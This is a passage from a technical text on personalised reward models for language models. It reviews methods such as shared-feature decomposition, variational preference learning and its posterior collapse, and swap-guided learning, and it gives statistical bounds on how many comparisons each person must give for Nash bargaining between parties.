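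The PRISM result is the most striking, because four answers reveal so little about a person, but it is also the most doubtful. Eldagla and colleagues reran the code released with LoRe and found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses reached the embedding model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the pretrained model. They report, based on correspondence with the LoRe team, that this fault caused the gap between the published figures and their own. The fault may not explain everything, since it should have helped a pooled model trained on the same files just as much. But until someone repeats the experiments with corrected data, the gains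 in the table are weak evidence.

### Separating what people share from what divides them

A weight vector mixes two things: what nearly everyone likes and what is peculiar to one person. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, splits it into

θ_i = θ̄ + δ_i,

where θ̄ is the same for everybody and δ_i is person i's deviation. The weights can have either sign. The fit maximises the likelihood of all the comparisons together, with one penalty on the size of the shared reward and another on the size of the deviations. The second penalty pulls a person's reward towards the shared one when their answers are few, which statisticians call shrinkage. Setting every δ_i to zero afterwards leaves a single reward for everybody, so the drop in accuracy measures what the personal parts contribute.

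Eldagla and colleagues also tested their model on real data from 200 people in Community Alignment, a study with 15,000 participants in five countries. These people had made a median of 225 comparisons, and the model used the same frozen Skywork embedding as LoRe. It predicted 67% of held-out answers, against 64% for the pretrained model, but removing all the personal deviations changed the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This was still true without the penalty on deviations, and among people with at least 200 comparisons. For 60 newcomers, fitting a personal deviation was no better on average than assigning them the shared reward, and was 1.2 points worse with 5 answers and half a point worse with 50. LoRe, run on the same data, reached 99.5% on its training comparisons and 61% on new ones, so it had mostly memorised the answers.

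Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could detect disagreement between people. They built an artificial population of 60 personas who wanted clearly different things, so that some personas made opposite choices on 37% of the response pairs. Each persona's own reward predicted its held-out choices 40 percentage points better than a randomly chosen other persona's reward did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the same advantage was about zero. They also planted a disagreement in PRISM by taking the real embeddings, removing any existing preference along one direction, and making half the users like that direction and the other half dislike it. With 15 comparisons per user, the method's accuracy on held-out answers rose from 54% to 83%.

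So the personal deviations are either small or of a kind that the method can't detect, and the planted test only partly distinguishes these possibilities. The test put the disagreement into the embedding, where the method could detect it, but real people may disagree about things that the embedding barely captures. Skywork-Reward was trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues' experiment with the pooled model's last layer suggests that such training can leave out what divides people. Eldagla and colleagues say that the null result concerns this representation, this type of model and these data, and doesn't show that individual preferences are absent. Even among their artificial personas, the method matched only about half to their own reward direction.

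If every deviation δ_i is zero, all parties have the same reward function and prefer the same output, so they have nothing to bargain over. If the developer keeps deviations that don't improve predictions, the parties' estimated rewards differ mainly by chance, and the bargain becomes a compromise between estimation errors.

The shared part was much more stable. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people in half and fitted the model to each half separately. The two shared rewards correlated at 0.92 on held-out comparisons and predicted them equally well, although their 4,096 weights differed considerably, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (identical directions would give 1).

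### Preferences outside the span

Every personal reward in this form is a weighted sum of the same r features. The set of all such sums is the features' span, and the model can't represent a preference outside it, however many questions the person answers. If two outputs have the same feature values, the model gives them the same reward for everybody and predicts a 50 to 50 split between them, even for someone who always picks the first.

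The training raters determine which reward functions the shared features can express. Suppose Karl had not been among them, and all of them had weights proportional to Ines's, such as (4, 2) or (1, 0.5). The fit would then need only one feature, 2·detail + humour, because nothing in the data would separate the two qualities. Karl's reward is 2·humour − detail. If detail and humour vary equally and independently among the outputs, his reward is uncorrelated with this feature, and his estimated weight comes out near zero. He then appears to have no preferences, although he picks the funny answer over the detailed one 95% of the time.

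Including Karl in a Nash bargain with a poorly estimated reward can do more harm than leaving him out. Suppose he and Ines are choosing between a detailed answer and a funny one, and both get the plain answer if they disagree. Under their true rewards, the bargain picks the funny answer, which gives Ines a gain of 1 and Karl a gain of 2, because the detailed answer would leave Karl worse off than no deal. But suppose chance gives Karl an estimated weight of +0.05 on the one feature. His estimated gains are then 0.1 for the detailed answer and 0.05 for the funny one, and the bargain picks the detailed answer. If chance gives −0.05 instead, both answers appear to leave him worse off, so there is no deal. Nash's rule ignores units, so the small size of the estimate doesn't reduce its effect on the choice.

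Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves a theorem about how varied raters need to be. It assumes a fixed set of users with rewards of the shared form, where each user's best response beats the next best by at least some minimum amount. Regret is the reward users lose when the system doesn't give them their best response. If the users' weights vary in every direction that could change somebody's best response, a simple learner that keeps acting on its latest estimates keeps its total regret below a fixed limit. If they don't, the worst-case regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time. A bargain probably needs more variety than this. A direction that never changes anyone's favourite can still change how much they like their second choice, which decides whether a compromise beats a coin flip between people's favourites.

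Barreto and colleagues' simulation was very unlikely to run into this limit, because 60 random raters almost always cover all 13 properties between them, and no new rater cared about any other property. The limit is more likely to affect real minorities, because a fit with a small r misses a rare preference for the same reason that a mixture model misses a small group. Raising r widens the span but makes it easier for the model to memorise its training data. Developers can also add features by hand, for qualities such as safety or factual accuracy, if they already know which ones are missing.

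A developer can check whether a person falls outside the span of the shared features by repeating some questions a week later. The model predicts poorly both for someone like Karl and for someone who clicks at random, but Karl will mostly give the same answers again.

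## Inferring a person's preferences as a latent variable

A model with shared features has to fit new weights to each new person's answers. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a network on many people's comparisons to infer a description of a person directly from their own comparisons. This description is a latent variable z, an unobserved vector. The network returns a probability distribution over z, which can be broad after two answers and narrower after eight. But Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that on realistic text the method often gives everyone the same description.

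### An encoder and a decoder

With language models, the method works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. For each of the person's comparisons, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and the rejected response.
3. An attention layer combines the results and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every entry of z. Steps 1 to 3 make up the encoder.
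4. A second network, the decoder, takes the embedding of any output x and a value of z drawn from that distribution, and returns a reward r(x, z).

The decoder is the same for everyone, so two people's rewards can differ only through z. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the entries of z, so the model is more flexible than one with shared linear features. The developer needs to know which answers came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues paired each training comparison with four or eight different samples of the same person's other answers, and found this essential for training the encoder on larger datasets.

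The policy also takes z as an input. During training, the developer samples z from a fixed distribution, the prior, and rewards the policy according to r(x, z). For a real person, the encoder infers z from their answers and the policy uses it. One policy can then serve many people, provided their inferred vectors fall in the region the prior covered.

### The training objective

Write D for one person's comparisons, with winners w_j and losers l_j. Given z, the Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of all their answers

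P(D | z) = Π_j σ(r(w_j, z) − r(l_j, z)).

Nobody knows z, so the developer has to average over its possible values, weighted by the prior p(z), which is usually a standard normal distribution for each entry:

P(D) = ∫ p(z) · P(D | z) dz.

A mixture model has a sum over K groups in this place, which is easy to compute. Here there is a continuum of possible people, and z has 1,024 entries in Kim and Kim's experiments, so the integral is out of reach. The encoder's distribution q(z | D), or q for short, provides a way round it. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

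log P(D) = log E_q[ p(z) · P(D | z) / q(z | D) ],

where E_q is the average over values of z drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

log P(D) ≥ E_q[ log P(D | z) ] − KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log( q(z | D) / p(z) ) ].

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. The developer trains the encoder and decoder together to maximize its sum over people. The gap between the two sides shrinks as q approaches the exact distribution of z given the person's answers, so a tighter bound also means a better encoder.

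The first term rewards the model for predicting the person's choices. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for moving away from the prior. For a normal q and a standard normal prior it equals

½ Σ_k (μ_k² + s_k² − 1 − log s_k²),

where k runs over the entries of z. It is zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, which is the encoding of a person about whom the encoder has found out nothing. Placing someone far from the centre costs something, and so does placing them precisely.

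Suppose z is a single number and the reward of a long answer exceeds that of a short one by 2z. A rater with z = 1 then picks the long answer 88% of the time. If a rater has picked the long answer three times out of three, maximizing the likelihood alone makes the estimate of z infinite. The prior shrinks the estimate by penalizing large values of z, so the most probable z is 0.88 after those three choices and 1.75 after thirty long answers out of thirty.

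Developers usually multiply the penalty by a weight β. Kim and Kim average the first term over a person's comparisons, of which there are at most eight, so a true lower bound would need a weight of about 1/8. Their main setting for β is 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 40,000 times smaller. An encoder that optimised this objective perfectly would treat each answer as if the person had given it 40,000 times, and would be almost certain about everyone's preferences. At such weights, a narrow q is no evidence that the model has inferred a person's preferences precisely.

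### Rewards squeezed between 0 and 1

To deal with the very different reward scales of different users, Poddar and colleagues change what the policy trains on and leave the reward model's own objective alone. In place of r(x, z), the policy receives the user's average probability of preferring x to outputs y from the dataset:

average over y of σ(r(x, z) − r(y, z)).

They tried simpler remedies in a maze where users prefer different goals. Dividing each person's rewards by their mean worked very badly, probably because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary and the mean can be close to zero. Dividing by the largest reward worked reasonably well. The average probability did best in the maze, but the two methods did about equally well in a task with a robot arm.

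This is a sensible way to train a policy, but as a utility the new number is a personal Borda count and has the same faults as the pooled one. Maria and Tom have identical utilities, but Maria answers more consistently. Her average probabilities of preferring A, B and C to the other two outputs are 0.89, 0.55 and 0.06, and Tom's are 0.76, 0.54 and 0.20. The distance from C to A is now 0.82 for her and 0.57 for him, so bounding the rewards has only reduced the ratio between these distances from 2 to about 1.5.

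The squeezing also distorts the spacing of outputs on each person's own scale. On Maria's raw rewards, B lies 0.61 of the way from C to A. If most outputs in the dataset are about as good as C, A and B win nearly all their comparisons easily, and B moves up to 0.85. If most are about as good as A, B drops to 0.37. In the example with two mirror-image parties, the first dataset makes B the Nash solution and the second makes the solution a coin flip between A and C. For someone whose choices are perfectly consistent, the average probability is the output's rank among the others. A developer who wants a Nash bargain should therefore use the raw r(x, z), because Nash's rule doesn't need people's scales to match and the squeezing removes information.

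### Posterior collapse

Poddar and colleagues simulated all their users. In the Pets dataset, every user ranks descriptions of a bird, a dog, a cat and a rabbit. The two types of user agree on the best and worst animals but disagree about the middle two. Two harder datasets use UltraFeedback responses scored by GPT-4. In one, half of the users choose by helpfulness and half by honesty. The other adds users who choose by instruction-following or truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues reported 75% accuracy with two types, compared with 50% for a pooled model. In their plots, the two types formed separate clusters of z.

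Kim and Kim's plots also showed two clean clusters on Pets, but on the datasets with two and four types the users merged into a single cloud. They diagnosed posterior collapse, a common failure of variational models in which the encoder's distribution for every input becomes the prior. The decoder then does not use z, and the model reduces to one pooled reward. With four types, this happened in all six settings they tried (Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with three values of β), and accuracy was about 57%, the same as the pooled model's.

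They give two reasons for the collapse. Noisy answers about long, varied texts are hard to compress into a vector, so early in training z carries little that the decoder can use. The decoder can also predict a good share of choices from the full prompt and response, without knowing who is choosing. The size of the penalty supports this account. At β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, even a divergence of 1,000 adds only 0.003 to the loss per comparison, while raising accuracy from 57% to 62% lowers it by roughly 0.02. A model that used z would therefore have a lower total loss, so training seems to have failed to find this better solution, and the penalty then collapsed a z that had never become useful.

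The two teams may disagree because their data differ. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all types of user agreed, so their pooled model stayed at 50% accuracy with two types. Kim and Kim's pooled model reached 62%, so their version of the data probably kept more pairs that a decoder can predict without z, which are common in real comparisons.

Kim and Kim's most useful diagnostic is a swap test. They exchange the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, then feed the result to the encoder as if it came from a new person with exactly opposite tastes. On Pets, the encoder built on the 3B model changed the sign of the mean of z and kept the spread the same, as one would hope. The encoder built on the 8B model returned the same mean and spread for a user and their opposite, so collapse isn't confined to difficult data. Oddly, Kim and Kim also report 75% accuracy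 on Pets for the 8B model, well above the pooled model's 61%, so either some runs kept part of the signal or the pooled baseline was poorly fitted.

### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim turned the pattern of the healthy encoder into a training signal. Their method, swap-guided preference learning, has three parts.

The encoder also processes each user's comparisons with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. A mirror penalty added to the loss is smallest when the means from the original and swapped comparisons point in opposite directions and their log-variance vectors point in the same direction.

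**A flow that keeps the mirror.** A normal distribution has one peak, which limits what q can express about a person. An inverse autoregressive flow bends it into other shapes through a chain of invertible steps, each of which rescales and shifts every entry of z by amounts that depend on the entries before it. These amounts also depend on a context vector c from the encoder. Kim and Kim split c into two parts, using the context c′ that the encoder returns for the swapped comparisons:

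c_d = (c − c′) / 2 and c_s = (c + c′) / 2.

Reversing a person's choices flips the sign of c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. The shifts use only c_d and the scales use only c_s, which keeps information about which response the person chose separate from information about the responses themselves.

**A stronger link to the decoder.** The decoder uses z to rescale and shift each entry of an output's embedding, whereas Poddar and colleagues append z to the embedding.

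| Accuracy | Pooled | Variational preference learning | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The swap-guided model didn't collapse in any of the settings, and it held up when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the answers. The gains were small, one point with two types and about five with four. Everyone in these populations belonged to one of a few types and answered by a fixed score. When each user gave only two to four comparisons, accuracy with four types was 58.1%, against 56.9% for the pooled model.

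It is also unclear how much each part contributes. With the 8B model, the flow and the stronger link reached 62.1% without the mirror penalty, and adding the penalty raised this by 0.1 of a point. With the 3B model, removing the penalty lowered the result by three points. The mirrored people are also unrealistic. Someone who reverses all of Maria's choices has the opposite personal taste, but also prefers muddled answers to clear ones and wrong answers to right ones, which hardly anybody does. An encoder could therefore satisfy the penalty by recording that Maria likes clear, correct answers, which is true of nearly everyone else.

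### Variational reward factorisation

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine an encoder with the shared basis rewards of LoRe. They blame collapse partly on inferring each user in isolation, and use the bases to let people with few answers borrow from the rest of the population. Each comparison gives a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance s_i², and the model multiplies these into one distribution for the user, with variance

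s_u² = 1 / Σ_i (1 / s_i²).

Each basis is a normal distribution in the same space. The closer the user's distribution is to a basis, the larger the weight of that basis's reward function, and the weights add up to 1. The penalty pulls users' distributions towards the mixture of all the bases, so the distribution of a user who has given few answers isn't forced towards one central point.

In the team's examples from PRISM, a user with three comparisons, all in one style, has a wide distribution (s_u = 0.75), and one with 19 consistent comparisons has a narrow one. A bargainer would like to see this measure of uncertainty beside each party's reward, but under the formula every additional answer lowers s_u, whether it agrees with the earlier ones or contradicts them. An answer to which the network assigns a large variance still lowers s_u, but by less. The spread also enters the distance to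 the bases, so two people with the same mean can get different weights because one of them answered more questions.

The model treats mixed taste as a second kind of uncertainty. For a pair of outputs, it computes the reward difference under each basis and uses the weighted variance of these differences to move the predicted choice towards 50%. Suppose a person puts equal weight on two bases, which give differences of 2 and 2 for one pair of outputs and 4 and 0 for another. The personal reward difference is 2 in both cases, but the model predicts 88% for the first pair and 78% for the second. The person may be sure that they value the qualities behind both bases equally, and further answers would not remove this variance. The variance also makes choice probabilities depend on more than the reward difference, which violates the first premise for reading a fitted reward as a utility.

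Still, predictions improved, with accuracy on PRISM reaching 61.8%, against 60.1% for a pooled model. The predicted probabilities also matched actual choices better, as average calibration error fell from 0.084 to 0.027. On the Reddit summaries with 150 comparisons per training user, accuracy rose by two points but calibration error didn't improve. Some of the 1.7-point gain on PRISM may come from a better shared reward. Lee and colleagues show that PRISM users are spread over all the bases, but they don't report results with the same weights for everyone. When Eldagla and colleagues removed the personal part of their own model, its accuracy on real people hardly changed.

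### What other teams found

Lee and colleagues also ran variational preference learning as a baseline, and it did worse than the pooled model on every dataset: 59.2% against 60.1% on PRISM, and 86.6% against 90.4% on the most diverse simulated users. A fully collapsed model should tie with a pooled one, so here the latent variable, or the decoder built around it, seems to have done some harm. (In the same comparison LoRe scored 60.0% on PRISM, level with the pooled model. Its published gain there was ten points, from files with the formatting fault.)

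Kalra and colleagues observed collapse in non-language tasks, specifically simulated control tasks with many state variables or long sequences of actions. Variational preference learning scored one to four points below a single pooled reward model in five of their six environments. For new users whose goal was missing from the training data, its accuracy averaged about 42%, worse than guessing, and varied greatly between runs.

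All three teams were proposing a competing method, and people tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline. But the teams used different data and base models, and Kalra and colleagues didn't work with text at all, so a single bug or unlucky setting probably doesn't explain their results. Poddar and colleagues' results still hold for the case they tested, in which users differ sharply and the developer has filtered out the pairs that users agree on.

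### A bargain between copies of the pooled reward

A collapsed model still returns a reward for Maria and a reward for Tom, each derived from that person's own answers, but the two rewards are the same function.

Suppose 60% of the population ranks the outputs A, B, C and 40% ranks them B, C, A. A collapsed model gives both groups the same pooled rewards, about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B then appears to be everyone's favourite, so it maximises the Nash product whenever the disagreement point is below B's reward. If B is really worth only 0.2 to the larger group, the correct solution gives A with probability 0.375. The developer would have little reason to suspect that no bargaining took place, because the agreement appears to give every party its first choice.

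Partial collapse is harder to spot. If the pooled rewards of A, B and C are nearly equal, as in the evenly divided population, small random differences between the parties' encodings determine which one each party seems to prefer, and Nash's rule gives these differences as much influence as firm preferences.

A developer can look for collapse in several ways, and most of them can mislead:

| Check | Result if the model has collapsed | How it can mislead |
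|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy with a pooled model of the same size | No gain | A poorly fitted pooled model makes z look useful |
| Count the entries of z whose mean varies between people | Few or none | Entries can vary with the questions and not the answers |
| Reverse all of a person's choices | Same encoding | The encoding may change because of tastes that everybody shares |
| Replace z with a random draw from the prior | Predictions get no worse | They get worse if all the real encodings sit together, far from the centre |
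| Use one person's z to predict another's answers | Predictions get no worse | People who really agree give the same result |

The number of active units, meaning entries of z that vary, is the weakest of these measures. With two types of user, variational preference learning had about 90% of its entries active in three of Kim and Kim's six settings. In those three, its accuracy was within about 0.1 of a percentage point of the pooled model's, which is less than the variation between its own runs. The encoder reads the text of the responses as well as the choices, so z can carry a lot of information about which questions a person happened to get.

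Swapping real people's encodings is the test closest to what a bargain needs, because it measures whether Maria's reward fits her better than Tom's does. The developer should run it on answers held out from the encoder and on pairs that people disagree about, since pairs on which everyone agrees make any difference look smaller. If the swap doesn't worsen the fit, the developer can plant a known disagreement in the data, as Eldagla and colleagues did, and train again. If the new model doesn't learn the planted disagreement, it has collapsed or can't represent it. If it does, the real people probably differ less than the planted ones, or in ways that the embeddings don't capture.

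## How many comparisons each person must give

Even a model that avoids posterior collapse can learn how Maria differs from other people only from her own answers. Each answer is a choice between two outputs, so it gives little information. Each person must give more answers if the bargain requires a more precise estimate of their reward, or if the model has more unknown weights to estimate from those answers.

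### The error in one difference

Suppose Maria compares x with y n times, and the true difference between their rewards is Δ. She picks x with probability p = σ(Δ). The standard error of the fitted difference is then roughly

1 / √(n · p(1 − p)).

At Δ = 1 she picks x 73% of the time, and the standard error of the estimate of Δ after n answers is about 2.26/√n. With 20 answers the standard error is 0.5, so Δ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0, where she is indifferent, to about 2, where she picks x 88% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 500 answers.

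Answers are most informative when the person is nearly undecided, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. Each answer at Δ = 3 carries less than a quarter of the information of an answer at Δ = 1. At Δ = 3 there is also a 38% chance that Maria picks x all twenty times, which would make the fitted difference infinite.

Bargaining requires comparing the differences between a person's rewards. In the earlier two-party example, party 1 has rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 for A, B and C, and the Nash solution depends on whether B lies above or below the midpoint between C and A. The analyst has to show that the step from C to B, 0.6, is larger than the step from B to A, 0.4. If half of party 1's answers compare B with C and half compare A with B, the gap between the steps reaches two standard errors after about 1,700 answers. A more consistent person with rewards of 4.5, 2.7 and 0, which put B at the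 same relative position, needs only about 250. That is close to the minimum, because a still more consistent person wavers too rarely for the analyst to measure the steps.

### The error with several features

A person is unlikely to answer 250 questions about the same three outputs. A model with shared features lets the analyst spread the questions over many outputs, because every answer helps estimate the person's r weights. But the analyst must then estimate all r weights from the same n answers.

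Suppose the feature differences between compared outputs all have length 1 and cover the r directions evenly. An answer never carries more than ¼ of a unit of information, and on average 1/r of that goes to each direction. After n answers each direction has at most n/(4r) units, so the standard error of each weight is at least

2√(r/n).

For r = 8 and n = 50, the lower bound of 2√(r/n) on the typical error in the weights is 0.8. If the person's reward differences are typically about 1, their weights are typically about 1 too, so the error is nearly as large as the weights. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 3,200 answers. The typical error in a predicted reward difference has the same lower bound, whatever the scale of the features, as long as the new pairs resemble those the person compared.

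An analyst can learn a particular trade-off from fewer comparisons by choosing which pairs of outputs to show. Ines, whose weights on detail and humour are 2 and 1, is undecided between one extra unit of detail and two extra units of humour. She is also undecided between five extra units of detail and ten of humour, but each answer to the second comparison gives 25 times as much information about the ratio of her weights. The analyst must be able to find outputs that differ this much, and Ines's reward must remain linear over that range.

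### What sharing across people saves

These figures assume that the r shared features are already known. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound for the case in which the analyst has to learn them. Each output has d known features, and every party's reward depends on the same r weighted sums of them. If one fit uses n comparisons from each of M parties, then with probability at least 1 − δ every party's error is at most a constant times

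√( (1/n) · ( r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ) ) ).

The error here is the root-mean-square mistake in the reward difference over the pairs that the party compared. Each term inside the bracket has its own source:

- r² comes from estimating the party's own weights. Other people's answers can't reduce it.
- d·r²·log d / M comes from finding the r shared sums among the d features. All parties' answers help with this, so the term shrinks as M grows.
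- log(M/δ) is the price of a guarantee that covers every party at once. It grows very slowly.

Fitting each party separately would replace the whole bracket with d. With the 4,096 features of the Skywork embedding, r = 8 and 1,000 people, the bracket is about 2,250, so sharing reduces the data needed by less than half. The bracket falls to about 100 with r = 8 and 100,000 people, and to about 325 with r = 3 and 1,000 people. These figures leave out the constants, which the theorem doesn't specify. If parties give different numbers of answers, n is the smallest of them, so the party that answered least limits the guarantee for everybody.

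The theorem also requires n to be well above d + log(M/δ). For d = 4,096, this suggests tens of thousands of answers from each party. Even the Reddit summary workers gave only about 3,750 comparisons each, fewer than the embedding's 4,096 features. A person who has answered fewer than d questions has left some directions untested. With ten times as many answers as features, a separate fit already gives a rough estimate, with an error floor of 0.63. So the theorem shows that sharing improves estimates that were already possible without it. It gives no guarantee for a person with five answers, although a shared model may still help there.

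A developer could meet the condition by compressing the embedding to a few dozen features, though this might discard information about how people's preferences differ. The developer could also have groups bargain instead of individuals. Zhong and colleagues allow a party to be a stakeholder group with several raters, and a group of 800 members who each gave 50 answers would supply 40,000. The group's reward would then be pooled, with the faults described earlier.

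Their simulation easily satisfies the condition. It has 24 parties, 24 features and three shared directions, and each party gives between 150 and 3,000 answers or twice that number. Joint fitting led to better Nash welfare than separate fitting at every sample size. They also prove that, for some problems of this kind, no method can reduce the welfare loss below a multiple of √(r/n), so the welfare lost in estimating a party's own weights isn't only due to a loose proof.

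### Many raters or many answers each

Should a developer with a fixed budget ask many people a few questions, or a few people many? Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that favours many people. It limits the gap between a model's average loss on the training answers and its average loss over the whole population. With losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

(1/(3M)) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·M·(W/n + U) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

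W is how much the loss varies from one answer to another for the same rater, and U is how much the average loss varies between raters. Asking each rater more questions increases n, which shrinks W/n but doesn't change U, so the bound stays above a fixed level however large n becomes. The bound goes to zero as the number of raters grows.

Suppose W = 0.04, U = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the developer can collect 10,000 answers. With 100 raters and 100 answers each, the bound is 0.043. With 1,000 raters and ten answers each it is 0.011, and with 10,000 raters and one answer each it is 0.006. For a fixed total number of answers, one answer per rater always gives the lowest bound. Barreto and colleagues prove a similar result for the best-fitting model in a class, though their bound has an extra term that grows with the size of the class. They add that when everybody agrees, a personal model can only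 make the bound worse, because it has more to learn and there are no individual differences to capture.

The advice to collect one answer per person makes sense for predicting a population, since a sample of a hundred people may be unrepresentative, but it can't produce a utility for any individual. No two answers come from the same person, so the data can't distinguish a population whose members disagree from one whose members are indifferent. The bound also concerns the gap between training loss and population loss, which can be small even when both losses are high.

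If 100 parties to a bargain share a budget of 10,000 answers, each gives 100. With r = 8, the error floor is then 0.57, and 100 parties may be too few to reveal all the shared features. A developer could first learn the features from a large crowd and then question the parties at length, but the parties would have to answer just as many questions however well the developer had learned the features.

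### Finding a favourite takes fewer answers

Many uses of a personal reward need only the person's favourite output. If Maria picks x over y 73% of the time, a majority of 21 answers favours y about 1% of the time, and a majority of 51 answers does so about 0.02% of the time. Going from 21 to 51 answers reduces the standard error of the estimated reward difference only from 0.49 to 0.32.

Kang proves a general version for users whose rewards are built from shared features. The data are comparisons of outputs drawn from the starting model, and each user's best response must beat the next best by some minimum amount. The expected regret then falls exponentially with the total number of comparisons, so getting it below ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/ε). Measuring a utility to within ε takes a number proportional to 1/ε². Making ε ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed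 number of comparisons for regret, but multiplies the number by 100 for measuring a utility.

The result depends on Kang's user-diversity condition, under which users' weights must vary in every direction that could change somebody's best response. A simple test is enough to establish it, though a population can fail the test and still satisfy the condition. Multiply each user's weight vector by itself to form a matrix with entries such as detail weight × humour weight, and average the matrices over users. If the average has full rank, the condition holds. Ines's weights (2, 1) and Karl's (−1, 2) give

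½ · [4 2; 2 1] + ½ · [1 −2; −2 4] = [2.5 0; 0 2.5],

which has full rank. Ines and someone with weights (4, 2) give [10 5; 5 2.5]. Its second row is half its first, so the rank is only 1. Adding a thousand more people with weights in the ratio 2 to 1 changes nothing. Zhong and colleagues assume something stricter, that the parties' weights vary to a similar degree in all r directions.

A method with a fast rate can still need a lot of data. In Kang's online simulation, ten users supplied 400,000 comparisons, about 40,000 each. Regret levelled off well before the end, but the run shows the shape of the regret curve over far more comparisons than any real rater will give.

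The minimum gap matters too. Kang defends it by arguing that people often disagree about close comparisons, so it is reasonable to treat tiny differences as ties. But the outcome of a bargain may well depend on a small difference. For the party with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, about 100 answers are enough to establish that A beats B at two standard errors, while establishing that B lies above the midpoint takes about 1,700. Choosing an agreement is also only a decision, so it doesn't require exact utilities, but the parties' positions may be close to the point where the decision changes.

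Choosing the questions can cut the number of answers further, as Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. Their method, UserAlign, works on one request at a time:

1. A generative model produces 20 text responses or 40 images, and a pretrained encoder gives each text response 64 features and each image 512.
2. The method fits the person's weights to their answers so far and keeps a set of all the weights that remain plausible.
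3. It shows the person the response that scores highest under the fitted weights, next to the one that could beat it by most under some plausible weights.
4. It stops when no rival could be better by more than a chosen threshold.

Pădurean and colleagues define "plausible" in two ways. The version with a guarantee assumes the person answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the set of plausible weights shrinks slowly. Their upper limit on the number of questions grows with the number of features d, the square of the number of responses and the inverse square of the threshold. For 64 features, 20 responses and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is about a million, ignoring constants. The practical version assumes the person's answers contain no noise, so each answer rules out every set of weights that disagrees with it.

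They tested the practical version with 960 people recruited online. Some played a described character and others answered for themselves. After 5 to 20 chosen questions, people preferred the selected response to the model's default 79–90% of the time. When the questions were random pairs, they preferred it 72–82% of the time, and they preferred a response picked at random 42–47% of the time. Among people answering for themselves about food, ten chosen questions gave 86%, against 77% for random pairs. For images, 20 questions gave 82% against 79%, but each figure had a standard error of more than three points, so the difference could be chance.

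Ten questions are a reasonable number to ask a user and enough to pick a good response from 20, but they leave at least 54 of the 64 feature directions untested. UserAlign assumes that a person always answers consistently, so it discards the information in how often they don't. It also treats every request separately, so the answers don't carry over to the next request. It finds a response that a party likes but doesn't measure how much worse the party would find a compromise.

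### The data that exist

Most real datasets contain far fewer answers per person than these calculations require. The table gives the floor 2√(r/n) for an estimate that uses only the person's own answers.

| Data | Answers per person | Error floor, r = 2 | Error floor, r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, half kept for fitting | about 4 | 1.41 | Weights not determined |
| Reddit summaries, newcomers | 50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
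| Reddit summaries, training users | 150 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Community Alignment, 200 people | 225 (median) | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Reddit summaries, all the data | about 3,750 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Only the last row is below 0.1, and it covers 40 paid workers judging one kind of text. Researchers usually don't use all of that data. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cuts the Reddit data to 100 or 150 pairs for each training user and 50 for each newcomer, to imitate the limited feedback that real users give. Its version of PRISM has 1,287 people with about six conversations each.

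Their method, meta reward modelling, is designed for this shortage. Like LoRe, it builds each reward from shared base rewards, but it also learns a common starting point for everyone's weights. A newcomer's weights start there and are updated with a single small training step on the newcomer's answers. During training, the method repeatedly adapts to 10% of a user's answers, tests the result on the rest, and adjusts the starting point and base rewards to improve later adaptations. It puts more emphasis on the users whose answers it predicts worst.

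Training each user's weights without the common starting point gave 63.1% accuracy on PRISM's newcomers, compared with 64.9% with the starting point and 64.2% for a pooled model. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2%, but with a newer embedding. Every method improved steadily as they increased the number of answers from each newcomer. LoRe, which has to learn each newcomer's weights from that person's answers, gained noticeably only when it had more of them. Methods that feed the earlier answers into a shared network did better with few answers.

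Cai and colleagues found that two base rewards worked slightly better than one and that adding more didn't help. People may differ in only a few ways, but with about four answers per person, a model could hardly benefit from a third base reward even if people differed in twenty ways.

### Shrinkage towards the crowd

The single small step in meta reward modelling keeps each new person's model close to the common starting point. This is a form of shrinkage, which almost every method that works with few answers per person uses.

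Market researchers have long had the same problem in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much of one product feature a person would give up for another. Each respondent usually makes only a dozen or so choices between products. Analysts commonly fit a hierarchical Bayes model, which assumes that people's weights are spread around a population average according to a normal distribution, and estimates the average, the spread and each person's weights together. In the simplest case, the result for one weight is

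estimate = w · (own estimate) + (1 − w) · (population average), with w = T² / (T² + s²),

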